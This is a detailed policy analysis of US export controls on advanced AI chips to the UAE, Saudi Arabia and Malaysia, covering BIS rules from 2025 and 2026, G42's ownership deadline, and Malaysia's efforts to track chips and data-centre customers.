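Microsoft and G42 made an assurance agreement in April 2024, when Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the Emirati company. They described it as a binding agreement in which the companies gave the American and Emirati governments assurances about the secure and responsible use of AI. The program that began in October 2024, by contrast, required the host government to give assurances of its own. The full text of the Microsoft-G42 agreement is not public, so outsiders cannot establish which of the duties above it contains, who holds administrator rights, or what happens if one side breaks it.

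Microsoft's chip licenses are separate from that agreement. According to *Microsoft's $15.2 billion USD investment in the UAE* (2025), the company built up the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100 chips in the country under licenses from the Biden administration, and licenses that the Trump administration approved in September 2025 allow it to ship the equivalent of 60,400 more. Microsoft describes the conditions only in general terms. It attributes the first licenses to its work on "strong cybersecurity, national security, and other technology conditions" and calls the safeguards in the later ones "updated and stringent". "Updated" suggests that the terms changed between the two administrations, but Microsoft doesn't explain how.

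Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, gave reporters a similar description. In remarks carried by Gulf Times, he said Microsoft had to satisfy "very strict conditions" on the cybersecurity and physical security of the chips, and that the licenses were "not just acts of faith." Smith joined G42's board after Microsoft invested in it, so he has an interest in persuading Washington that the arrangements are sound. The conditions may well be as strict as he says, but nobody outside the companies and governments can check.

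A senior Microsoft executive predicted that the license would be a "first step" toward approvals for other American companies and possibly for G42, according to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval 'first step' for Emirati access* (2025). Later that month the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 and for Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company. It made the approvals conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which it did not publish. That phrase could describe almost every duty on the old list, so it is unclear whether the two companies must name their customers, admit American officials or let the United States monitor their computers continuously.

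### Should the conditions be public?

The US Export Control Reform Act generally requires officials to withhold license applications and decisions from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. Companies have commercial reasons to support this, because a license file can contain customer names, prices and expansion plans. Secrecy also helps protect the site, since a thief would benefit from knowing where the guards patrol or which software detects tampering. A government may also accept oversight more readily if its neighbors and domestic critics cannot read the terms.

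The first argument for publication is that BIS has already published this kind of information. Its 2025 list included the 15-minute response time, the ban on windows and the categories of people to exclude, but not each site's own security plan. BIS evidently thought it could disclose the standard without disclosing how a particular site met it.

Publication would also help companies and governments that have not yet reached a deal. A smaller operator in Brazil or Thailand has to guess what BIS accepts, which Microsoft knows from experience. A government negotiating with Washington cannot compare its terms with those the UAE accepted. Legislators in the host country may not know whether foreign officials can enter a local site or read its usage logs.

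License conditions could be published in part. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) invited comments on its November 2026 rule, it told companies submitting confidential information to provide a public version as well and to justify what they withheld. The same method would work for license conditions. BIS could publish the kinds of duties, who carries them out and what they report, while removing customer names and details of a site's defenses. The security argument against publishing this much is weak, given what BIS published in 2025. The diplomatic argument is harder to answer, because the terms a host government would most like to keep quiet, such as visits by American officials, are also those its public has the strongest reason to know.

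## What did the UAE and Saudi Arabia accept in return for chips, and how have their terms changed?

To obtain American AI chips, the UAE offered to end the dealings of G42, its main AI company, with Chinese suppliers, invest in the United States, and align more closely with American security rules. Since July 2026, listed Emirati government bodies and companies have been able to receive advanced chips without an American license. G42's place on that list expires on April 6, 2027, and by then it must become a US company or apply again. Saudi Arabia's state-backed AI company, Humain, promised to avoid equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, but chips for the kingdom still need a license.

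### G42's break with Huawei

In 2024, G42 gave up its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, according to *UAE's Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, an article on the cryptocurrency news site CoinGape that relays Bloomberg's reporting. Microsoft invested in G42 and made an assurance agreement with it the same year.

These commitments covered only G42, so an Emirati ministry or telephone operator could still buy from Huawei. They also did not end American suspicion. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026), a critical analysis of US policy, describes how the State Department later hinted that it was still uneasy about sending sensitive technology to the UAE, perhaps because of G42's reported ties to Huawei. Members of Congress also repeated US intelligence agencies' warnings about the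 country's wider relationship with China.

### The May 2025 framework

The United States and the UAE agreed on a framework for AI cooperation during President Trump's Gulf visit in May 2025. The American plan to supply up to 500,000 chips a year, a fifth of them to G42, would have needed nearly 1 gigawatt of additional power each year, so five years of full deliveries would roughly fill the planned 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

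In return for chips, the UAE promised to match its data centers at home with investment in data centers in the United States. It also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology. The announcement did not specify which laws would change or when.

The UAE has also made a much larger pledge, to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States. American officials treat this kind of money as a real return. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official, told members of Congress that Emirati investors had nearly brought the American chipmaker Cerebras back from the dead, according to *كيف حول الاستثمار الإماراتي شركة خاسرة إلى جوهرة تكنولوجية في أمريكا؟* in the Dubai newspaper Al Bayan. Cerebras lost $177.7 million on revenue of $24.6 million in 2022. In 2023 its revenue was $78.7 million, 83 percent of it from G42. Cerebras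 sold shares to the public in May 2026.

G42's orders clearly helped Cerebras at a difficult time, and Al Bayan portrays G42 as the hero. But G42 placed the orders well before the May 2025 framework, so they were not something Washington gained from it. They did give an American chipmaker a reason to want G42 to keep its access to US technology.

### From 500,000 chips to 35,000

Chips arrived much more slowly than the announcements suggested. The UAE and Saudi Arabia still needed licenses under the 2023 controls. According to Just Security, the Commerce Department reportedly approved sales only after pressing the UAE to act on its investment pledges. The first licenses, issued in autumn 2025, covered only American operators.

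In November 2025 the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300 chips each for G42 and Humain. Just Security estimates that each allocation would fill a 100-megawatt data center. G42's share was about a third of the 100,000 chips a year it had sought, and Humain's was less than 6 percent of the 600,000 chips over three years that it had advertised.

Only a "first batch" of the approved chips, of unknown size, had reached G42 by July 2026, according to Just Security. The approvals still changed the UAE's position, because Washington had now agreed to let an Emirati company own some of the chips itself, subject to the unpublished security and reporting requirements.

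### The July 2026 rule

BIS replaced this approach with a list of approved recipients on July 10, 2026. The rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, appeared in the Federal Register on July 14. BIS did not seek public comments first because the law does not require it to for export control rules of this kind.

The rule moved the UAE out of Country Groups D:3 and D:4, which cover countries of concern for chemical and biological weapons and for missile technology, and into Country Group A:5, the list of Washington's closest export control partners. The UAE is the first Arab country with that status, according to *Major US boost for UAE* (Ata, 2026). The same table also marks members of international export control arrangements, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime. The UAE is not marked as a member of any, so its new status rests on Washington's judgment.

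Exporters can ship many sensitive goods to an A:5 country without applying for a license each time, under an exception called Strategic Trade Authorization (STA). These goods include military items, some satellites, and equipment for oil production, desalination and civil nuclear power. BIS limited the exception in the UAE to approved recipients.

In July 2026 BIS still required a license to send advanced chips to the UAE, exempting only listed recipients. It was not enforcing this requirement for other A:5 countries, except for companies with a parent from China or another arms-embargoed country. *US Extends EAR Enhanced Favourable Treatment to the UAE*, a summary by the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, also says the license requirement continues despite the UAE's removal from D:4.

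| Recipient in the UAE | Advanced AI chips without a license | Other sensitive goods under STA | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes | None |
| Eight US companies and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes | None |
| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
| MGX, an Abu Dhabi AI investor | No, but BIS intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
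| Everyone else, including state-owned companies | No | No | Not applicable |

The eight American companies are Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. They can also use STA to obtain equipment that protects a site, such as thermal imaging cameras.

The list allows the Emirati armed forces, but not a state-owned oil company, to import advanced AI chips without a license. A Dubai bank that wants its own servers needs a supplier with a license, but it can rent computing power from Microsoft or G42. BIS requires every "end user" of a license-free shipment to be on the list. The term presumably means whoever holds the chips, because the approved cloud companies could hardly serve any customers if it included everyone who rents them. The approved companies have therefore become the main source of advanced computing power for other businesses in the UAE.

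A company that wants to join the list can ask BIS for an advisory opinion. The Commerce Secretary then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The Defense and Energy Departments helped review sites under the 2024 preapproval program, but the July rule gives them no formal role in these decisions.

### Did the July rule end American oversight?

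Just Security argues that G42 can now buy millions of chips without the security conditions that the Commerce Department attached to earlier shipments. It also argues that the rule removed limits on Chinese customers' remote access to data centers in the UAE, because those limits were in the licenses. The article describes this as surrendering one of America's most valuable geopolitical assets, its control over computing power.

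The argument about security conditions is strong because the Federal Register text does not make guards, staff vetting, usage logs or chip counts a condition of a company's place on the approved list. It also has no provision keeping the November 2025 conditions in force. If those conditions applied only through G42's licenses, BIS gave up its main means of adding to them when it stopped requiring licenses.

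Approved recipients are still subject to the controls in Part 744 of the export regulations, which cover prohibited uses and users. Under those controls, a shipment for a company with a Chinese parent still needed a license, even if the chips were going to an approved company's building. BIS also has an Export Control Officer in the UAE, who works with the local authorities to detect diversion. The UAE has accepted this American presence on its territory, but BIS does not say whether the officer can visit data centers.

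Just Security also writes that G42 can now build giant data centers "at home and abroad", but the approval in the UAE rule covers only recipients in the UAE. In July 2026 G42 could already take chips to many other countries without a license because BIS was not enforcing the worldwide requirement there.

Under the earlier system, BIS could refuse a particular shipment or add a condition to it. Under the list, it decides once whether a company is a trustworthy recipient and has much less occasion to ask questions afterward. BIS expects about 50 fewer license applications a year as a result, which is a small number, but a single application could cover thousands of chips.

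The American companies' and Emirati agencies' approvals have no end date, but G42 must satisfy the US government again within nine months of the rule taking effect to keep its approval.

### What would make G42 a US company?

In the rule's introduction, where it explains its reasons, BIS states that if G42 and Core42 "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 6, 2027, they must apply to keep their approval. The regulation itself provides only that the approval expires automatically on that date unless BIS gives notice otherwise. G42 could therefore still need BIS to act before the deadline even if it becomes a U.S. company, and it could win a renewal without doing so.

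BIS did not define "US company." Export control experts told EnterpriseAM (*Will G42 become a US company?*, 2026) that they had never seen such language and did not know how seriously to take it. They could not tell whether G42 would need to register in an American state, sell a majority of its shares or place its most sensitive operations under a separate American board. The Commerce Department did not respond to EnterpriseAM's request for comment.

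Elsewhere in its chip rules, BIS usually looks at where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. If it applied that test here, G42 could not qualify just by registering a company in Delaware. Selling a majority of its shares to several American investors might not be enough either, because G42 would still have its head office in Abu Dhabi and might have no American parent. Selling control to one American company would fit the test much better.

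Emirati officials have promised that G42 will be "mostly owned by U.S. investors", according to a report that Just Security quotes. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors, according to Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026). On September 4 Bloomberg reported talks on selling a majority stake, and CoinGape added that G42 had not completed a deal and had declined to comment.

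G42 may also want American investors for ordinary financial reasons. It was in exploratory talks to raise billions of dollars while it expanded into France and Italy, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات*. Its investors already include Microsoft, the American private equity firm Silver Lake and Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund. A sale of shares would therefore not by itself show that Washington had forced a change in G42's ownership.

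Experts who spoke to EnterpriseAM offered different explanations for the deadline. Washington may have wanted a way out if chips or computing power reached China, or leverage in wider negotiations with the UAE, including those over the $1.4 trillion pledge. The Trump administration may also want a stake in G42, like the one it took in the chipmaker Intel. The published rule is consistent with all of these explanations. Concern about China fits most easily with BIS's treatment of the American companies, which it considers less of a diversion risk and gave no deadline.

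American ownership would damage one of G42's main products. G42 sells "sovereign AI" to governments and important industries in the Middle East and Africa, promising that customers will keep legal and political control of their data and computing. With a warrant, American law enforcement can demand data that US companies hold anywhere in the world. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, told EnterpriseAM that US ownership would "fatally compromise" a pitch that depends on freedom from US law.

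The damage to G42 would depend on why its customers chose it. A foreign ministry that chose G42 to avoid American courts would have a good reason to leave, but a hospital that only wanted its records to stay in the region might care less.

The UAE has some bargaining power over the condition. Microsoft and Silver Lake, which have influence in Washington, would lose if G42 could no longer buy chips. Emirati investors also hold stakes in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. But the default favors the United States, because G42's approval ends in April 2027 if nobody acts.

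### What changed in November 2026

The November rule kept the Emirati list. It requires a license for advanced chips going to the UAE, except to preapproved recipients. Holland & Knight calls the requirement "new", but in substance it already applied in July. Its legal basis probably changed. In July BIS enforced part of the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide requirement against the UAE. In November it abolished the worldwide requirement, so it needed a separate one to keep the same control.

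The larger change for the UAE is the limit on renting computing power to Chinese companies. BIS placed this control in Part 744 of its regulations, which approval under the July rule does not override. G42, Microsoft and even an Emirati ministry would therefore need a license for new chips if their data center provided more than 12 million TPP of computing power to Chinese customers. The 35,000 chips approved for G42 in 2025 would fill about 486 GB300 servers. Four of these servers would exceed the threshold, so G42 could use less than 1 percent of the chips for Chinese customers before the control applied.

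The November rule answers much of the criticism about remote access that Just Security published four months earlier. Suppliers must now obtain customer checks, which also give Washington a way to learn about G42's customers. But the rule did not restore standards for guarding the buildings, vetting staff or protecting model weights. G42's old license may also have limited Chinese customers more strictly, but its terms are secret, so outsiders cannot compare it with the rule.

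The November rule gives G42 another reason to become American, because it would need licenses to equip data centers in Malaysia, Brazil and the other three newly restricted countries unless it had an American parent.

The Bureau of Industry and Security could lower the UAE's status if the country tolerated evasion of the November rule. As an A:5 country, the UAE would lose more from a downgrade than most countries would.

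### Humain and Saudi Arabia

Humain planned to obtain 600,000 chips over three years, an average of 200,000 a year, which was twice the annual number G42 sought. The servers alone would need more than 1 gigawatt of power. To win American approval, Humain pledged not to buy Huawei equipment. Like G42's promise, this covered only the company itself and did not stop other Saudi companies or ministries from buying from Huawei.

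According to Just Security, Humain received the same allocation as G42 in November 2025 and at least some of the chips in December, and Saudi government services have reportedly used them. The number delivered is not public. In May 2026 Humain executives gave few specifics about their expansion on a prominent Saudi podcast, and some listeners mocked them online. Saudi officials had already begun to emphasize applying AI over training new models. If the kingdom does this, it may need fewer chips than Humain's announcement implied, but it would still need a dependable supply.

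The UAE and Saudi Arabia began from the same legal position, since both were in Country Group D:4 when the 2023 rule took effect. The UAE left D:4 in July 2026, but Saudi Arabia did not. The November rule restored the license requirement for groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, as Morrison Foerster explains, so Humain has no place on the list equivalent to G42's.

BIS has explained why it included the UAE but not why it left Saudi Arabia out. In the Federal Register notice, BIS cites the UAE's role in the American war against Iran, its designation as a Major Defense Partner in 2024, its more than $1 trillion of investment in the United States, and its controls on the import, export and transshipment of sensitive goods. BIS has had officials in the country to observe those controls, though experts can debate how good they are.

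The war probably best explains the timing. According to Just Security, the administration wanted to reward a close and vocal supporter. The UAE's status rose only after it cooperated in the war, more than a year after the AI framework. The notice suggests that a company's promises are not enough to earn this status, because most of the reasons it lists concern the Emirati state's actions. Saudi Arabia signed a broader AI partnership with the United States in November 2025 but did not receive the same treatment.

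According to Just Security, an arrangement favoring the UAE over Saudi Arabia and Israel is unlikely to last, and both of those countries will probably ask for similar terms. Riyadh might accept an American role in Humain as part of such a deal, or it might prefer to seek a license for each purchase and keep the company Saudi.

### The conflict of interest allegations

Some critics suspect that private business dealings helped the UAE. Sheikh Tahnoon, the national security adviser who controls G42, bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency company founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy, Steve Witkoff. The Commerce Department later approved G42's first chips. Just Security suggests that the family ties "may also have helped" bring about the July rule. The White House denies any conflict of interest.

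The purchase gave people close to the president a financial connection to the man who controlled a company seeking American licenses, which warrants scrutiny whether or not it affected the licensing decisions. But the order of events does not prove that the stake led to the chip approvals. G42 received far fewer chips than it wanted, officials delayed the deliveries for months, and Humain received the same allocation in the same round. The UAE's investments and its support in the war also gave the administration policy reasons to help it.

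The allegations could still affect how long the terms last. In November, Morrison Foerster noted predictions that Congress would closely scrutinize the administration's approach to chip diversion. BIS made the July rule without a vote in Congress, and a later administration could change it the same way.

### Which promises bind the state?

The UAE government and G42 have made different promises, although the country's national security adviser controls G42. A government can change laws and admit officials, while a company can change only its own conduct. The table lists their promises separately, along with Humain's.

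| Promise | Who made it | To whom | Who has to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give up Huawei equipment and the ByteDance stake (2024) | G42 | United States | G42 |
| Assurances on secure and responsible AI (2024) | Microsoft and G42 | Both governments | The two companies |
| Match data centers with investment in the United States (2025) | UAE government | US government | The UAE |
| Align national security rules (2025) | UAE government | US government | The UAE |
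| Security and reporting requirements (2025) | G42 and Humain | US Commerce Department | Each company |
| Avoid Huawei equipment | Humain | United States | Humain |
| Move G42 to majority American ownership (reported in 2026) | Emirati officials | US government | G42 and its owners |

A company's promise is easier to enforce than a state's. If G42 breaks a rule, BIS can take it off the list without affecting the UAE's A:5 status or the supply of chips to Microsoft's data centers in the country. Lowering the UAE's status would be more disruptive because it would also affect military and energy goods. Washington may hesitate to do that to a partner whose bases and investments it needs.

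A company's promise also binds only that company, so Abu Dhabi could put a new project in another state-backed company that had never promised to avoid Huawei, although that company would need its own license or approval for advanced American chips. The alignment promise would cover every company in the UAE, but only to the extent that the government wrote it into law and enforced it.

Majority American ownership of G42 would go further than the company's earlier promises. American courts could act directly against the majority owners, so Washington would no longer depend only on threatening to withhold the next shipment of chips. The UAE would keep its authority over the land and buildings, but Sheikh Tahnoon could lose control of the company that was meant to make the country an independent AI power.

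## How have Malaysia and the other countries named in the November 2026 rule responded?

Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil have no equivalent of the UAE's list of approved recipients. Since November 19, 2026, a company in any of these countries has needed a US license for advanced AI chips unless its headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States. Malaysia is the most exposed because it has built the most data center capacity and some of the demand comes from China, as Matthias Hendrichs, an adviser to AI companies, explained in CNA's *US chip export curbs test Southeast Asia's AI ambitions*.

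The Malaysian government has told operators to obey the American rule but has not made it part of Malaysian law. Singapore has asked Washington for easier access for its own companies.

### Malaysia backs away from Huawei

In May 2025 Malaysia came close to building a national AI system on Chinese hardware. The Strategic AI Infrastructure program, made public on May 19, would reportedly have been the first deployment of Huawei's chips and servers outside China, according to the US-ASEAN Business Council's *Malaysia Underscores Commitment to Due Diligence in Sovereign AI Efforts* (2025). The plan was to install 3,000 advanced GPUs by 2026 as the core of a national network of data centers. The Prime Minister's Office and the Ministry of Communications were reportedly among the program's first users.

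Two days later the Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) distanced itself from the program, which it treated as a private-sector project. BIS had recently warned about the risks of advanced Chinese chips whose production may have violated US export controls. MITI said it would comply with applicable export control laws while keeping sovereignty over its AI policy.

The program's early users included the prime minister's own office, which is hard to reconcile with the private-sector label. The program involved few chips, less than a tenth as many as the United States later approved for G42, and Malaysia did not need an American license to buy from Huawei. But it did need American chips for the much larger commercial data centers it was attracting, which probably explains why it reversed course so quickly after a warning from BIS.

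### A permit for chips that leave the country

According to the US-ASEAN Business Council, MITI clarified a month later, in June 2025, that Malaysian law still did not class Nvidia's chips as controlled goods. The clarification came amid reports that a Chinese company had used such chips in Malaysia to train a language model.

In July 2025, under pressure from Washington, MITI began requiring permits to move high-performance AI chips of US origin. The requirement covers export, transit (passing through Malaysia on the way to another country) and transshipment (transfer between ships or aircraft on such a journey). The Straits Times dates it to July 2026, but this appears to be a mistake, because *Malaysia's Trump Tariff Deal Part II* (Yin, 2025) already described Malaysia's cooperation with the United States on export controls as extending to AI chips in November 2025.

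Malaysia's 2025 permit requirement applies to hardware that leaves the country or passes through it. A company would need a permit to send a server from a data center in Johor to Shanghai, but not to rent the same server to a customer in Shanghai, because the server would stay in Johor. The requirement therefore did not cover remote access, which BIS made the main target of its rule sixteen months later.

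### The security clauses in the trade agreement

On October 26, 2025, President Trump and Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim signed the Agreement on Reciprocal Trade in Kuala Lumpur. Malaysia wanted to protect its exports after the United States raised tariffs, and the agreement set the US rate on Malaysian goods at 19 percent instead of the threatened 25 percent. The agreement also contains broad security commitments, although MITI's *Agreement on Reciprocal Trade (ART)* presents it as a way to align standards "without compromising national laws or sovereignty".

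Under Article 5.1, if the United States restricts imports from another country for reasons of economic or national security, it can notify Malaysia, which must then adopt "a measure with equivalent restrictive effect" or agree with Washington on a timetable for doing so, according to the text in the World Trade Institute's *Malaysia*. For example, if the United States banned imports of Chinese AI servers and notified Malaysia, Malaysia would have to introduce a similar ban and could not easily repeat the Huawei project.

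These matching measures are meant to address a "shared" concern. Yin, writing for the Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian policy institute, thinks "shared" may be the critical word in the article. On this reading, Malaysia could decline to match an American restriction by showing that it did not share the concern behind it. But the agreement has no procedure for settling disputes, so Washington would largely decide whether to accept Malaysia's answer, and it could threaten to end the agreement if it rejected that answer.

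Article 5.2, on exports, bears more directly on chips. It requires Malaysia to "align with all unilateral export controls in force by the United States" and to ensure that its companies do not "backfill or undermine these controls". Backfilling means supplying customers with something that American companies may no longer sell them. Washington could argue that a Malaysian data center backfills when it rents computing power to a Chinese company that cannot buy the chips.

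The United States would probably also argue that the duty to align covers the November 2026 rule. The article does not specify whether "in force" means the controls that existed when the two leaders signed or those that exist at any given time. Under the second reading, Malaysia agreed in advance to follow rules that BIS had not yet written.

Malaysia would carry out this duty "through its domestic regulatory process", so American export controls would not automatically become Malaysian law and Malaysia would have to write its own measures. This wording probably does not excuse it from acting. Yin, discussing a similar reference to Malaysia's domestic laws in Article 5.1, concludes that a government without a suitable law could be expected to make one.

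The other commitments in Article 5.2 are weaker. Malaysia agrees to cooperate, consistent with its own laws, toward restricting its nationals' dealings with organizations on the US Entity List. It will also "explore" a system for reviewing foreign investment in critical infrastructure and other sensitive sectors.

In return, the United States "may take such cooperation into account" when it administers its export controls, but it is not obliged to. Yin suggested that this could lead to easier access to advanced chips. However, a little over a year after the signing, BIS named Malaysia among the five countries it considers a higher than normal diversion risk.

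Article 3.4 would also limit Malaysia's oversight of American operators. Malaysia could not require American companies to hand over technology or source code, or to prefer a particular technology, as a condition of doing business in the country. Its regulators and courts could still demand source code for a specific investigation, including one into an American-run data center.

### Is the agreement in force?

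The agreement was not in force as of late November 2026. It takes effect 60 days after the two governments notify each other that they have completed their legal procedures, unless they agree on another date. MITI said in February 2026 that Malaysia had not ratified it. In July, Johari Abdul Ghani, the minister of investment, trade and industry, said the government would carry out assessments and consult MPs before deciding whether to ratify it, according to The Star's *MPs to be engaged before US trade pact ratification, says Johari* (2026).

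The latest description of the agreement's status comes from Geoffrey Williams, an economist who runs a consultancy in Malaysia, not from an official. He said in late November that it "remains unratified", according to VietnamPlus' *Malaysia steps up tariff talks with US to cap duties at 19%* (2026). Even if the two governments had exchanged notifications that week, the 60-day wait would have lasted until late January 2027.

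Malaysia also had less reason to accept the security clauses in exchange for a lower tariff rate after the US Supreme Court ruled in 2026 against the reciprocal tariffs that had pushed it to negotiate. Before the ruling, Yin had warned that such a decision could void the agreement.

On November 25, 2026, the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs of up to 18 percent on Malaysian goods under another legal basis, Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, which targets unfair foreign trade practices. The official reason is excess manufacturing capacity, which is unrelated to data centers. But the rate could rise to 25 percent if the United States is dissatisfied with the results of its talks with Malaysia and with Malaysia's commitments under the 2025 agreement, according to Malaysiakini's *US proposes tariffs of up to 18pct on Malaysian goods*.

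Malaysia also relies on the agreement when doing so helps its case. "You (US) promised us a 19 percent tariff rate," Johari said in response to the proposal, according to Malaysiakini's *'You promised us 19pct'* (2026). He wants all American tariffs on Malaysian goods, including a 10 percent forced-labor tariff that began in July, to total no more than 19 percent.

The agreement therefore gives Washington leverage, although it does not yet bind Malaysia. American officials could consider the clause on export controls, among other commitments, when they set the tariff, so Malaysia's handling of chips could in principle affect its furniture and electronics exporters. The timing makes this more plausible, because the United States expects to announce the final tariff in the first quarter of 2027 and data centers that already serve Chinese companies have until February 17 to obtain licenses.

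### What Malaysia told its data centers

Johari told companies to follow the November rule in his first detailed response to it, on November 18 at an Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting in Shenzhen, China. "If you are not prepared to comply, then you should not operate in Malaysia," he told reporters, according to The Straits Times' *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (2026). He described the chips as strategic assets and said the American rules would give investors "clear direction", according to a Reuters report in AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026).

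His position on buyers is easy to defend, since a company that wants American chips has to accept the conditions under which American law allows their sale, as it would a seller's contract. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reported his remarks roughly this way, as a duty on operators that want US-origin GPUs. The statement in Shenzhen went further by addressing every data center operator in Malaysia, including those that already have their chips or use none from the United States.

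Johari also admitted that he did not fully understand the rule. Malaysia was asking American officials about the licensing requirements and data center services for third parties, the part of the rule that matters most to operators with Chinese customers. He promised to inform all 117 approved data center projects of the requirements once Washington had communicated them.

Some of the 117 projects are running and others are still under construction. Johari put their combined maximum power demand at about 23,500 megawatts, nearly five times the planned capacity of the Abu Dhabi campus. That averages about 200 megawatts per project, the size of Stargate UAE's first phase. However, the total includes unbuilt capacity, and many of the sites will run ordinary cloud services rather than AI chips.

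On November 24 the United States added Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company under investigation over suspected chip diversion, and six related entities to its trade blacklist. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. In response to the listing, MITI had the Malaysian Investment Development Authority (MIDA) tell operators not to host, lease space to or provide services to any of the seven.

The Malaysian notice restricts landlords more than the American listing does by itself. The Entity List requires a license to send American goods to a listed company. The Malaysian notice also covers a landlord in Johor who rents the company an empty room, which doesn't involve sending it American goods. MITI's action resembles what Article 5.2 of the unratified agreement would have required, though Malaysia was not bound by it.

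Malaysia disputed one detail of the blacklist, saying that only two of the three companies the United States listed as Malaysian were Malaysian, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls*. The exception is probably PT Megaspeed International, since "PT" is the usual prefix for an Indonesian company and Megaspeed has an Indonesian subsidiary with almost the same name.

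Amir Hamzah Azizan, Malaysia's second finance minister, was as accommodating as Johari. He said on November 25 that "we will comply" with whatever rules the relevant country sets. He also said Malaysia had not approved the shipments in question.

### A law to count the chips

The government is less prepared to enforce the rules than these statements suggest. On December 1 Johari asked the United States for a list of the companies that import Nvidia's AI chips into Malaysia. "We do not even know who is importing these chips," he told Parliament, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. Malaysian customs needs the names to create records and check whether anyone later ships the equipment abroad.

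This gap is remarkable because the permit requirement had existed for over sixteen months. A permit system works when exporters apply or customs knows which goods to look for. If officials don't know who received the chips, a company can ship them out without a permit and the government may never notice. On November 18 Johari said that Malaysia had received no evidence of data center tenants illegally re-exporting chips, but the government had so little information that this is only weak evidence that none did.

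Johari announced on November 12 that Malaysia would require data centers by law to disclose how many GPUs they import and how much electricity they use. The government also wants to know who operates each site and where it is.

The chip count and the power figure would be more useful together. TrendForce's power estimate for Nvidia's newest servers implies that 1,000 chips need about 2 megawatts. If a site declared 1,000 chips but used 50 megawatts, the ministry would know that most of the electricity was going to something other than the declared chips.

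However, the ministry might not be able to tell what the other 48 megawatts were powering, because Johari later limited the disclosure duty to GPUs "subject to US export controls". The power could be going to undeclared American chips, GPUs that the law exempts or ordinary servers. The ministry would have to carry out an inspection or ask further questions to find out.

The scope of the limit is also unclear. Taken literally, it could cover almost every Nvidia GPU, since American-designed goods can fall under US export regulations even when they need no license. Johari presumably means only the advanced chips. Huawei's chips are harder to classify. They are not American, but BIS has warned that manufacturers may have made some of them in violation of US controls, and American lawyers could argue that those chips are subject to the regulations too.

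If Parliament adopts Johari's wording, the US government will in effect decide which chips Malaysian companies must declare to their own government. If BIS removed a chip from its controls for commercial or diplomatic reasons, Malaysian operators would no longer have to report it, even though it would use as much electricity and do the same work as before. A Malaysian definition based on computing power would avoid this problem and also cover Chinese hardware.

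Malaysia may have chosen the narrower limit because it addresses Washington's immediate concern and places fewer demands on companies that use no American chips. It also avoids making Chinese operators disclose hardware that neither Malaysian nor American law restricts. Johari has not promised a general register of AI computing power, so the plan would not give Malaysia complete information about its own industry.

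The law will also come too late for the first American deadline. The Digital Ministry is drafting a Digital Infrastructure (Data Centre) Bill and expects to introduce it in Parliament in 2027 if the government approves it. It is unclear whether this bill will include the disclosure duties. MITI says it is already gathering information about customers, but when Johari answered questions in late November, it had no details from operators about customers based in China.

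The state government in Johor has the same problem. Johor hosts about 60 percent of Malaysia's data centers, and Lee Ting Han, the state official in charge of investment, was unsure how much computing capacity there was leased to companies that the United States has barred, according to The Straits Times. Chip suppliers must now obtain the results of operators' customer checks before shipping, so they could know more about some Malaysian data centers than either government does.

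Royce Tan, the MBSB Research analyst, recommended that Malaysia first set up a secure, confidential way for companies to report, according to The Straits Times. Operators promised their customers confidentiality, so a company may hesitate to give the ministry names that could end up in Washington. Johari has not said whether Malaysia would share the information with the United States.

### Is Malaysia enforcing American law or its own?

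Malaysia is enforcing its own law on the movement of chips, but it is also passing on American rules that have no clear basis in Malaysian law. This difference determines whether a Malaysian court could punish an operator that ignores the rules.

| Measure | Source of the duty | What Malaysia can do about a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Permit for moving US-origin AI chips out of or through the country (2025) | Malaysian law | Enforce it through its own customs and courts |
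| License for advanced chips, and for serving Chinese companies above the threshold (2026) | American law | Investigate only if the conduct also breaks Malaysian law |
| Refusal of service to seven blacklisted entities (2026) | Malaysian government notice based on an American list | Unclear |
| Disclosure of chips and power use (planned) | Malaysian law, with American controls deciding which chips count | Enforce it once Parliament has passed the law |

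Johari's warning differs most from Malaysian law on the second measure. An operator that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese company without an American license may lose access to new chips, but it is not clear that it has broken a Malaysian law. Johari said on November 12 that he could not see which law Malaysia would use to investigate Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's local unit, if it had bought GPUs for its own use in data centers. By November 18 Malaysia was investigating Speedmatrix anyway. The investigation could reflect new information or American pressure, and it may concern whether chips left the country rather than who rented them.

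Malaysia and the United States also treat missing information differently. BIS presumes that a supplier knows of a prohibited use if a data center will not provide enough information about its customers. Johari wants to know who re-exported the chips and to see the shipping documents before he acts. "We cannot simply accuse," he said, according to AsiaOne. An operator that withholds customer information could therefore lose its supply of American chips without the Malaysian authorities having a case against it.

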